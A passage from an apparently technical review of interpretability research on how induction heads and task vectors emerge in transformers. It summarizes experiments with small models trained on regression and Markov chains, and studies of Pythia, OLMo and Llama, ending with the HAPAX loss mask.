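Both studies include Pythia 1B. Researchers could use its published checkpoints to compute FV scores for the three heads that lost induction and for other heads in the same layers that never did induction. If the former induction heads turned out to be FV heads, Xu's attention sinks and the heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw change from induction to FV heads would be the same heads seen on different text. If the former induction heads scored no higher than the others in their layers, then a head could lose induction without starting to encode tasks, at least in this model.

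## When task vectors appear in small transformers

Pythia and OLMo learned from ordinary text, and nobody can list the tasks in that text or say how often each occurs. Researchers can instead train small transformers from scratch on tasks they define, so they know which task produced each sequence and can often calculate the best possible prediction for it. They can also change the number of tasks, save the model as often as they like, and repeat the training from different starting weights.

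Most of these studies test whether a hidden state encodes the task, but not which heads put that information there. These tests can show under what conditions task vectors appear, and sometimes when. Only a study that also measures induction heads can show whether copying emerged before task vectors.

### Replacing the examples with a vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests small GPT-2-style models on linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden list of six weights, $w$, which the model can infer only from the examples in that prompt. An example consists of six random numbers, $x$, followed by the answer, $y = w \cdot x$, the sum of each number times its weight. The model sees up to 63 examples and has to predict the answer for a new $x$. The main model has three layers with four heads each and was trained on 76.8 million prompts.

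To look for a task vector, the researchers ran the model on a set of examples and took the hidden state at one of the answers. They copied it into a second prompt containing only a placeholder token and a new $x$. With the copied state, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a model with no information about the task. Giving the model the examples themselves worked a little better. The vector seems to have encoded more than which of the six clusters the task's weights were drawn from, because it removed almost four fifths of the error. Given the spread of weights that the paper states, identifying the cluster would remove only about a third.

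Attention patterns suggest that the model keeps a running summary of the task. In the second layer, each answer attends to itself and the previous answer, and each new $x$ attends to the answer just before it. Copying the state from the second layer also usually worked best.

The researchers varied the number of weights from four to nine and the depth from three to eight layers, and found the clearest task vectors with four to seven weights and three to five layers. In deeper models, the information seemed to be spread over several layers. In an eight-layer model, the copied state was almost useless, though the model could still solve the tasks from examples. A model can therefore infer a task without a task vector that this test can detect.

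The vector was also clearest just before further examples in the prompt stopped improving the predictions. In a four-layer model with five weights, this was around the fourth example. The experiments test finished models, so they don't show when task vectors appear during training.

Whether task vectors appeared also depended on the prompt format. They appeared when each answer came straight after its $x$. When the researchers put an extra token between them, like the arrow in "hot → cold", they found no sign of task encoding, although Hendel and colleagues had extracted task vectors from such a token in large language models. The paper suggests that an arrow is a natural place for a large model to summarize the task because it already has a meaning in ordinary text, whereas it has no such meaning for a small model trained on regression.

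The researchers could strengthen task vectors by training for them directly. They added a second term to the loss:

$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big) + \ell\big(M(z, x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, y_{\text{test}}\big)$$

The first term is the model's error when it predicts the next answer from the prompt $P_i$, which contains $i$ examples. The second is its error when it is given only the placeholder $z$ and a new input, and $\tau_i$, the hidden state from the $i$-th example, is copied in at a chosen layer. In eight-layer models trained this way, the copied state worked about as well as the examples if it came from a middle or late layer. The models did as well as before on ordinary prompts and better on some unfamiliar ones, such as those where the rule changed partway through.

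Literal copying could hardly have helped on these tasks. The regression inputs are random real numbers, so the same $x$ never occurs twice. Another task used 1,000 possible tokens and nine rules of the form "multiply by $a$ and add $b$". Even after 63 examples, the chance that the current token had already appeared as an input was about 6%. Copying repeated tokens therefore seems unlikely to have been a step towards these task vectors, although the paper doesn't report induction scores and some heads may have learned to match similar inputs.

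### Encoding and decoding

Han and colleagues followed a small model during training and distinguished two things it has to learn. Encoding means giving different tasks hidden states that are easy to tell apart. Decoding means using those states to carry out the right computation for each task.

Their prompts also used linear regression, with 16 weights of which only four were nonzero. Those four always formed one of four fixed groups. A model that hasn't identified the group has to solve for up to 16 unknowns and may need 16 examples, but once it has identified the group, it has only four unknowns and needs about four examples. The error after a few examples therefore shows whether the model has identified the group.

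Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 20 examples per prompt. At first, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the errors resembled those of a method that solves for 16 unknowns. Around epoch 10 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training), the error on one group dropped abruptly and its hidden states separated from the rest. The errors on the other three groups fell less then, and fell again around epoch 40, when all four groups had separate hidden states.

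To test whether the model used this encoding, they took the average hidden state for one group at layer 5 and patched it into prompts from another group. At epoch 20, the hidden states formed only two clusters, one for the group the model had learned first and one for the other three. Patching among those three groups did not raise the error, but patching from one cluster to the other raised it sharply. By the end of training, patching between any two groups raised the error.

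The model therefore had about as many procedures as distinguishable hidden states. Han and colleagues conclude that encoding and decoding depend on each other. The patching results support the claim that decoding depends on encoding, but the simultaneous timing is weaker evidence that encoding depends on decoding. Encoding a task helps little until the model can use the encoding, and the model can't carry out a task-specific procedure without information about the task. Training would therefore tend to develop the two together even if one started slightly earlier.

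#### Separate jumps for separate tasks

The four groups were equally difficult, but the model didn't learn them all at the same time. In two of three repeated runs, one group again improved separately from the others, while in the third all four improved together. With six groups and 24 weights, the model learned one group after about 100 epochs, another after about 200, and the remaining four only after about 300. Separate jumps like these could also explain why average FV scores rise gradually in Pythia.

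Similar tasks may never get separate hidden states. Han and colleagues tested eight groups in two families, with some active weights shared within each family but none shared across families. The two families separated around epoch 5, but the groups within each family stayed mixed and had the same error throughout.

In another experiment, they trained one model on four kinds of regression: linear, sparse linear, quadratic, and leaky ReLU, which treats positive and negative values differently. The model learned all except quadratic regression, but its hidden states for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Removing heads one at a time suggested that the three learned tasks relied on the same heads. If one procedure solves several tasks, a model has little need to encode which one it is doing. However, the paper's appendix refers to the same plots but reports clearly separated hidden states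 for a mixture of linear, polynomial and sinusoidal regression, so the evidence from removing heads is more dependable than the overlap in hidden states.

#### Decodability in language models

Han and colleagues measured this separation in OLMo-7B with a score called task decodability. They assigned each hidden state to a task by a vote among its ten nearest neighbors. The score is the share assigned to the right task, at the layer where this share is highest.

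The score depends on which tasks the researchers compare. Hidden states for translation and arithmetic would be easy to separate just because the inputs look different. Han and colleagues therefore compared tasks within two sets, each with one kind of input. Six tasks pick out a type of word from a sentence, and six combine binary numbers. Each set also has a control task with random answers, which makes seven classes, so guessing would score about 0.14.

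In the finished Llama-3.1-8B, the decodability score predicted how well a task vector would work. On tasks with clearly separated hidden states, such as AND and picking out nouns, patching in the right average state raised accuracy by up to about 14%, and patching in the control's state lowered it by up to about 15%. On tasks whose states overlapped with the control's, such as XOR, the changes were about 2% and 6%. Further training of the last ten layers left decodability on the binary tasks at 0.43, while training the first ten instead raised it to 0.85 and accuracy to 90.2%. This fits the idea that early layers encode the task.

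In OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy rose gradually between steps 1,000 and 500,000, without the sudden drops in error seen in the small model. Induction heads had probably already formed by OLMo's first checkpoint, so most of the rise in task encoding probably came after them, which is consistent with function vector heads emerging after induction heads. But Han and colleagues tracked hidden states and accuracy, not induction heads, so their curves show when tasks become decodable but don't show that copying came first.

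### A task vector as a blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derive what a task vector might consist of in a simplified transformer. The model uses linear attention, and the task is a matrix $W$ that turns each input into its answer, $y = Wx$. After an earlier step has brought each input and its answer together at one position, an attention layer can estimate $W$ from the examples and apply it to a new input $q$. Apart from a constant factor, its prediction is

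$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$$

This formula weights each answer by how much its input resembles $q$. If every possible input has its own direction, only an example with the same input receives weight, and the model copies that example's answer. It is a softer form of induction, and the earlier step does much the same job as a previous-token head.

When the prompt also contains an arrow between each input and its answer, the first layer can fill the arrow positions with weighted sums of the examples:

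$$\tau = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\; \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are learned. Dong and colleagues propose that $\tau$ is the task vector and that it acts as a single example when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations.

For example, suppose the task is to swap two symbols, represented by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The prompt contains both examples, $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and $(0,1) \to (1,0)$. If the query is $q = (1,0)$, only the first example's input matches the query, so the model correctly predicts $(0,1)$.

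Now replace the examples with a task vector that weights each by one half. The blended input is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and so is the blended answer. For $q = (1,0)$, the prediction is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which supports both symbols equally. Different weights don't solve the problem. The matrix that the model estimates from the blended example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \beta_1\beta_2 & \beta_2^2 \\ \beta_1^2 & \beta_1\beta_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

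To swap the symbols, the two diagonal entries must be zero and the two off-diagonal entries nonzero. But $\beta_1\beta_2$ is zero only if one of the weights is zero, and then one of the off-diagonal entries is also zero.

More generally, a single example can produce only a matrix of rank one, whose outputs all lie along one line. If such a matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both must lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that require mapping both $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, except for copying and something like negation.

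The experiment used Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. In the mixed version of each task, some inputs need the forward rule and others the reverse, as in "a → A, B → b". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Task vector, forward | Task vector, reverse | Task vector, mixed | Examples, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| English to French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
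| Present to past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98 | 100 |

The upper and lower case result is the clearest, because the model got every mixed prompt right from examples but only about half right with the task vector. With the vector, it produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The translation and tense results are less informative, since the model also did much worse on the mixed versions when it had the examples. Antonyms always run in both directions, and Dong and colleagues treat them as the negation case.

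Taken literally, however, the theory predicts too many failures. In the two-symbol case, the task "copy the symbol" has the same blended input and blended answer as the swap, so both tasks would produce the same task vector. A rank-one matrix also couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" if the letters had independent directions. Yet Llama-7B copies and capitalizes well. It must use the vector for more than estimating a matrix, perhaps to select a procedure that later layers already implement, as Todd and colleagues suggested for function vectors. If so, the mixed tasks might fail simply because the vector blends two instructions.

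Other results also only partly support the idea that a task vector acts like a single example. In a small linear model, the task vector performed about as well as one example. In Llama-13B, a task vector with no examples in the prompt scored 85.2% on linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, compared with 56.2% for one ordinary example. The vector also scored higher on translation (73.5% compared with 57.8%) and about the same on factual knowledge. A vector that combines ten examples may represent the task much better than any one of them.

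The derivation also helps explain why small models might not form task vectors at an arrow. In the linear model, the vectors there did not reduce the error, and performance was the same on prompts with and without arrows. Randomly deleting tokens during training made the vectors useful, because they then served as a backup for lost examples. In the small models that failed to encode the task at an extra token, such a backup may have been unnecessary.

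Dong and colleagues prove that a model with these weights can be at a point where the gradient is zero, so training would not change it. They don't prove that training reaches this point or show when the steps toward it happen. Their formula connects task vectors to a soft form of copying, but they don't address which develops first, and both could develop at the same time.

### Identifying the task or counting in the sequence

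Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured task vectors and induction heads throughout training. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of transition probabilities. The researchers fixed a set of chains before training and drew each training sequence from one of them.

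A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can count what has followed the current state, which an induction head can do by averaging over all earlier occurrences. Or it can work out which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's transition probabilities, stored in its weights. With 128 chains, an ideal predictor that identifies the chain gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while one that counts needs about 10,000 to do nearly as well. But only counting works for chains outside the training set.

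Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer models on 8 to 1,024 chains for a million steps. To detect induction heads, they measured the share of the second layer's attention that went to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. With ten states, evenly spread attention would give a share of about 0.1, and they counted an induction head as present when the share was above 0.45.

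All the models began by predicting states according to how often they had appeared in the sequence, whatever the current state. What they learned next depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | What the model learns next | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Identifies the chain, first from how often states occur and then from transitions | Never forms |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts transitions, then identifies the chain | Forms first, then gives way |
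| More than about 7,000 | Counts transitions | Forms and stays |

The upper boundary is extrapolated from how long the models took to go from counting to identifying. This delay grew with the number of chains, and the researchers estimated the number at which it would become infinite. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that models had memorized, gave about 5,000.

#### Task vectors without induction heads

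In the models that identify chains, the second layer spreads its attention widely instead of matching states. It averages a representation $\lambda$ of every pair of neighboring states:

$$v_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, and $v_n$ is the task vector after $n$ states. The last multilayer perceptron combines $v_n$ with the current state to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues patched the vector from one chain's sequence into another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. In a model with 64 chains, the vectors formed increasingly distinct clusters during training, and the information they contained about the chain grew towards its maximum of 6 bits.

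With 64 chains, the model never forms an induction head, so its task vectors can't have developed from one. They don't need the previous-token step either, since patching had similar effects when models identified chains only from how often states occur and the first layer still averaged over the whole sequence.

The vectors seem to encode how likely each training chain is, not the transition frequencies themselves. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes the same arrangement in models trained on rolls of loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains. Suppose a model was trained on rolls of two dice, and the rolls so far make it 80% likely that die A produced them. Its hidden state contains about 0.8 times the task vector for A plus 0.2 times the one for B. As more rolls come in, the mixture approaches the vector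 for the right die.

Yan and colleagues analyze only hidden states, so they report no induction scores. But induction heads would be of no particular use in predicting their dice rolls. Each roll is independent of the one before, so the rolls that followed earlier sixes are no more informative than any others.

For tasks outside the training set, they found that models recorded statistics from the sequence in a different part of the hidden state, nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. This part appeared only when training had included many tasks, which is consistent with the move from identifying to counting in the Markov models. They also found that task vectors failed altogether on sequences containing a hidden string of brackets scattered among random tokens, where predicting the next bracket required more than any short stretch of the sequence.

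#### Which circuit forms first

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower boundary as a race between induction heads and a circuit that identifies chains. Above this boundary, induction heads form after about the same number of steps however many chains there are, while learning to identify chains takes longer when there are more to memorize. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first gets more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. With 94 chains, some of the 64 runs that differed only in their starting weights formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

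Two interventions support this account. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state, which induction heads need, roughly doubled the number of chains required for an induction head to form. Giving the last multilayer perceptron the identity of the chain, which made memorizing easier, raised that number about tenfold. For example, a model trained on 150 chains would normally form an induction head first, but with slower previous-state attention it would learn to identify chains without forming one first.

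In a further test, Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out induction heads. Models with a residual stream about 100 numbers wide, enough for one number per possible transition, still learned to identify chains. With enough training chains, they also learned to predict sequences from new chains by storing the transition frequencies in the averaged vector. The strong claim that task inference requires copying is therefore false for these models. The weaker claim that copying helps could still hold for language models, which face a much wider range of tasks.

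The upper boundary seems to depend more on decoding than on encoding. In a simplified model of the task-vector circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the number of chains the model could handle by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that represents pairs of states made almost no difference. A model may therefore be able to distinguish many tasks before it can use those distinctions to make predictions.

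#### From induction to task identity in one head

Between the two boundaries, induction heads come first and task encoding later, as in Pythia. The model has only one head per layer, and the change takes place within the second layer's head, which goes from matching the current state to averaging over the whole sequence. Its induction score falls as the task vector forms, much like the scores of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt tracked.

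The layer has only one head, however, so training had to reuse it, and the change can't show that induction heads make especially good starting points. Models with fewer chains also build the same circuit without going through induction. The earlier stage could still help, because counting and identifying chains from transitions both require the first layer to attend to the previous state, which it already does in a model that has formed an induction head.

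The runs with 94 chains share the same data and design, but only some form an induction head. Training them for long enough would show whether the models that learn induction first are faster or slower to identify the chains from their transitions.

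## Small transformers that pass through several circuits in turn

If task inference builds on copying, a model that learns to infer tasks should reuse something it built while learning to copy. It might reuse a whole attention head, or just one step of a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation). The Markov-chain models that went from counting transitions to identifying chains had only one second-layer head, so they had to reuse it. Other studies of small transformers intervene in training to find out which parts of an early circuit survive and whether those parts help the next circuit form.

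### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called clamping. From the start of training, clamping holds part of a network's activity at the values a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learns as usual. If the rest then forms much sooner, having to learn the clamped part had delayed it, which checkpoints alone can't show.

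The transformers had two attention layers with eight heads each and no multilayer perceptrons. Each sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters and then repeated one of them, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. The labels changed from one sequence to the next. The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed and accuracy reached 99.99%.

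A toy model shows how a plateau and a sudden drop can arise. Three vectors learn together, and the loss depends on their product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j,k} \left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The starred letters are the target values. The gradient for each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is multiplied by the other two, so each hardly changes while the others are close to zero. Once all three have grown a little, the loss drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ start at their targets, the plateau disappears and the loss falls smoothly. A smooth curve therefore suggests that only one part is left to learn.

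In the transformer, clamping the attention pattern of a previous-token head made little difference. Clamping the whole first-layer step shortened the sudden drop in loss from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When the researchers clamped the induction head's attention to the right label, the model only had to learn to output that label, and the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that three subcircuits have to form, one to record the previous token, one to match the current token to it, and one to copy the attended label to the output. Adding more kinds of characters delayed the matching step, and adding more labels delayed the copying step.

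A later circuit could therefore reuse one of these steps without the others, but the rest of the network must be able to read that step's output. When Singh and colleagues gave new models a fully trained first layer, they learned much faster if the layer came from a model with the same starting weights. First layers from other models did the same job but wrote their results in different directions in the residual stream.

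#### Why several induction heads form

All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction. Removing any head except the strongest had almost no effect. The model was about 98% accurate with only the strongest head, and also with only the other seven. When trained as the only second-layer head, each of the eight could still learn the task, but more slowly.

The later heads might form to correct the mistakes of the first, but the evidence is mixed. On sequences that the strongest head got wrong, the others tended to do worse than usual, perhaps because those sequences were harder. However, two of the later heads were almost perfect at copying the two labels that the strongest head copied worst.

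This redundancy would let one of the heads switch to task encoding while the model could still copy. But the redundancy doesn't show that training would favor such a head over one that had never done induction.

### Three phases on the way to task inference

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed a task they call in-context meta-learning, which a model can't solve by copying. Suppose "lamp" has label 7 in one task, 12 in a second and 30 in a third. The prompt shows four other items with their labels, all from the same task, and ends with "lamp". The model has to infer the task from the examples and then recall the label that "lamp" has in that task. As with the antonym prompt, part of the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

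The main experiment used three tasks, 64 items and 32 labels. The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a multilayer perceptron. It went through three phases, and accuracy leveled off after each of the first two:

| Phase | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the final item to itself | From the final item to itself | 30–40% |
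| 2 | From the final item to the labels | From the final item to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | From each label to its item | From the final item to the labels | 100% |

In Phase 1, the model doesn't use the examples. It has learned the three possible labels for "lamp" but has no way to choose among them, so it is right about a third of the time. In Phase 2, it uses the labels in the prompt but not how they are paired with items. In Phase 3, it combines each label with its item, which gives it enough information to identify the task.

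It may seem odd that labels would help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this using a simpler version with two tasks, in which each of $K$ items has a different label. Suppose "lamp" is 7 in one task and 12 in the other. If 12 appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 7. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise, the model has to guess. Their formula for the accuracy simplifies to

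$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The predicted accuracies are 79% for eight items and 56% for 32, and models restricted to the Phase 2 attention patterns came very close to them. In the main experiment, the labels probably also give more direct clues, because randomly assigning 64 items to 32 labels makes some labels more common in one task than in another. Similarly, some of the Markov-chain models first relied on how often states occurred and later used transitions.

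To track the circuits, the researchers measured three kinds of attention in each layer. The prompt has nine positions, with the labels at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the final item at position 9. In the notation used for the induction score, the measures are

$$A_{9,9}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{9,2k}, \qquad \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{2k,2k-1}$$

The attention measures track the final item's attention to itself, its attention to the labels, and the labels' attention to their own items. The researchers marked a new phase whenever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, and the attention measures changed sharply at the same times.

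#### No induction head on the way

None of the three phases includes a standard induction head, since these prompts normally have no earlier "lamp" whose label the head could copy. In Phase 3, the second layer instead gathers information from the labels of other items. Minegishi and colleagues also ran an experiment with only one task, in which the final item always appeared among the examples with its label, and there a standard induction head formed in a single jump.

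The Phase 3 circuit and an induction circuit share a first step, in which the first layer combines each label with the item before it. The researchers infer that even a simple copying task contributes to the ability to infer tasks. This is plausible, but a shared step doesn't show that learning it for copying makes task inference develop sooner. A direct test would be to train a model to copy, switch it to the three-task version, and compare it with a model trained on three tasks from the start.

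The early phases aren't necessary for the final circuit. When the researchers restricted attention to the Phase 3 patterns from the start, the model went straight to 100% accuracy. Unrestricted models also reached perfect accuracy in a single jump when the prompt had 16 or more examples. When each item varied so much between appearances that its labels were hard to memorize, models skipped the first two phases. The final circuit still needs the labels that the model learns in Phase 1, but the model can evidently learn them without a separate phase.

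In Phase 3, the first-layer head stops attending from the final item to the labels, and the second-layer head starts doing so. Phase 3 therefore does not build on the attention patterns of Phase 2 either. A researcher who followed only one of these heads would have missed that this attention pattern moved from the first layer to the second.

#### Several heads at once

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head in each layer kept the Phase 1 pattern. The other two heads had the Phase 2 pattern around step 30,000, which was not visible in the accuracy curve, and ended up with the Phase 3 pattern. In a model with four heads per layer, two took on each role.

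A smooth accuracy curve can therefore hide abrupt changes in individual heads, which is another reason not to infer much from the gradual rise of FV scores in Pythia. The later circuit doesn't have to replace the early one when there are enough heads for both.

The Phase 2 circuit also suggests that the FV score may miss some heads that help identify the task. The circuit doesn't use the pairing between examples and labels, so it works just as well when the labels are shuffled. Similarly, a head that identified English-to-French translation from the French answers alone would still do so on the shuffled prompts used for the FV score, so patching in its average output might add little.

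Minegishi and colleagues found the same final circuit in a standard transformer with multilayer perceptrons. They also looked for it in the fully trained GPT2-XL, using prompts with two film reviews labeled positive or negative, then a third without a label. Attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was stronger in later layers. This fits the Phase 3 circuit, but an ordinary induction circuit could produce the same order.

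### When the later strategy helps the earlier one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a case where induction develops first and then disappears. They again showed a model two labeled characters followed by a third character of the same kind as one of them. This time, each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept its label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

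The model first learned to copy by induction. It later switched to a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning, in which it remembered which label goes with a character but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. The finished model chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time, even when the right label was next to the wrong character. If the right label was missing from the prompt, the model almost never produced it.

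The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy dominated. A model that copied would give the swapped label, and one that remembered would give the original. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from copying to remembering.

#### What the two strategies share

Under both strategies, the second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer, whose heads at first attend from each label to the character before it, as previous-token heads do, but later attend from each label to itself.

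Two experiments support this account. When the researchers put the final second layer and output weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as they had without the swap, except in checkpoints from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through a run, the model's strategy stopped changing.

A second-layer head's attention depends on the first layer's output, so the head can stop following the induction pattern without changing much itself. Changes in earlier layers could likewise explain some of the decline in the Pythia heads' induction scores. But other heads in those models keep high induction scores, so the previous-token information must still be available.

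#### Which strategy helps which

Singh and colleagues next trained models on sequences with randomly changing labels, so the models could succeed only by copying from the prompt. The models learned very slowly, even though induction had emerged quickly when they could also remember labels. The researchers suspected that training for the later strategy helped build the second layer that induction needed.

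To test this, they gave a new model the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary training run and trained only the rest. The new model quickly learned to copy. But those weights came from a model that had once used induction, so induction might have shaped them.

They therefore trained another model on prompts in which the right label was present but next to the wrong character, so the model could learn the later strategy but not induction. Its second layer and output weights still helped new models learn induction when taken from checkpoints between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Weights from earlier or later checkpoints did not help, and the researchers think the later ones had become too specialized.

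In this setting, training for the later strategy helped induction form, and the later strategy then replaced it. Induction did not help the later strategy form. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, induction never formed, but the later strategy developed on nearly the same schedule. A one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, also learned the later strategy.

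However, blocking attention to the previous token removed only the matching step of induction. The second-layer heads could still copy labels to the output, and the later strategy relies on this. The experiment is therefore evidence that induction isn't needed, but it doesn't show that the model can do without copying. The later strategy also doesn't involve inferring a task, because the model has only one label to remember for each character.

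#### A model of competition and cooperation

The researchers use the term "strategy coopetition" for this mixture of cooperation and competition. They capture it in a toy loss with two products that share the vectors $b$ and $c$:

$$\left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The shared vectors stand for the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ stand for the first-layer steps of induction and of the later strategy. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, so $d$ takes longer to learn. Because $\mu$ is positive, learning $a$ perfectly still leaves some loss, which only $d$ can remove. The simulation learns $a$ first, then shrinks it to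 zero as it learns $d$.

With $\mu = 0$, induction would be as good as the later strategy in the long run, and the model predicts that it would persist. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the training data, in which the final character and its match in the prompt had been different drawings of the same character. When they used the same drawing for both, which made matching easier, induction emerged and stayed. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

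Training therefore replaces an early copying circuit if another strategy does better on the training data. Copying names and repeated phrases still improves a language model's predictions at the end of training, so the model probably keeps at least some induction heads.

### Simpler statistics first

An early solution can also slow down the one that follows. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. Each sequence came from a new random chain, usually with two or three states, so the models had no fixed set of chains to memorize and had to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this setup assumes unlimited data.

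Like some of Gibson and colleagues' models, they counted transitions with an induction head. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head. For a chain with $k$ states, the best estimate of the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of times any state has followed $i$. If there are three states and $j$ has followed $i$ five times out of eight, the estimate is 6/11, or about 55%.

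The models began by giving every state the same probability. They then predicted states according to how often each had appeared in the sequence. They stayed at this stage for a long time before statistical induction heads formed and the loss dropped again. In a version where the next state depended on the previous two, models went through an additional stage, using the frequencies of single states, then of pairs, then of triples.

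To test whether the simple solution helped, the researchers trained models on two-state chains in which both states were equally common in the long run, so counting how often each state appeared was useless. These models learned the transition-based solution faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The researchers concluded that the simpler solution may delay the better one. But changing the chains could also have made the transitions easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the simple solution.

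However, their analysis of a simplified model supports the idea of a delay. On the original data, the first update pushes the first layer towards reading the current state, but it needs to read the previous one. This push disappears when both states are equally common. The first layer gets a useful signal only after the second layer has started to match states, much as in Muşat and colleagues' account of how induction heads form.

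Here induction is the later and more complex solution, so the result is not direct evidence about whether induction delays task inference. But it shows that a model can reliably learn one solution before another even if the first slows learning of the second. Edelman and colleagues leave open how often this happens in language models.

### Reuse in language models

These experiments make it plausible that circuits reuse individual steps. An induction circuit and a task-inference circuit can both depend on the first layer to combine neighboring tokens, and two strategies can share heads that copy labels. In language models, the shared part may similarly be an early-layer previous-token head rather than the induction head itself. If so, learning to copy might help other heads become FV heads, or the previous-token heads might have formed without any induction.

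The small models' tasks were also far narrower than language-model pretraining. Minegishi and colleagues mostly used prompts in which copying couldn't give the answer, so forming an induction head first would have helped the model little. In the coopetition experiments, copying and remembering gave the same answer on every training sequence, so the two strategies competed. Both copying and task inference help predict ordinary text, and a language model has hundreds of heads to divide between them.

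A mixture of the two would be closer to language. Minegishi and colleagues trained some models on data in which the final item sometimes appeared among the examples with its label. The more often this happened, the more smoothly accuracy rose. They plotted accuracy for these mixtures but not attention patterns. Measuring induction in the same runs would show whether an induction head forms first when copying sometimes works. Blocking that head would show whether the task-inference circuit takes longer to develop without it.

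## Training language models with little reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested whether task inference in language models depends on copying. They used a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The models still read ordinary text, including repetitions, but the loss leaves out every token that literal induction could have predicted. If task inference depends on copying, these models should learn it later, less well or not at all.

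### The loss mask

HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. In the sentence "the cat chased the dog until the cat fell asleep", with each word as one token, the pair "the cat" occurs twice, so the second "cat" is left out. The second and third "the" still count toward the loss because "chased the" and "until the" are new pairs, and "dog" and "fell" count for the same reason.

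The model's loss on a text is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $U$ is the set of positions at which the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$ is new.

This rule penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At the second "the", an induction head would predict "cat", but the next word is "dog". At the second "cat", it would predict "chased", but the next word is "fell". Copying fails at every position that counts, because the mask removes any pair of tokens that has appeared before. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the reliability of repetition is zero on the remaining tokens.

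Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with HAPAX and a control with the usual loss. Both used Pythia's architecture, settings and training text and started from the same random weights. Training lasted 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, and the mask removed 31.7% of those tokens.

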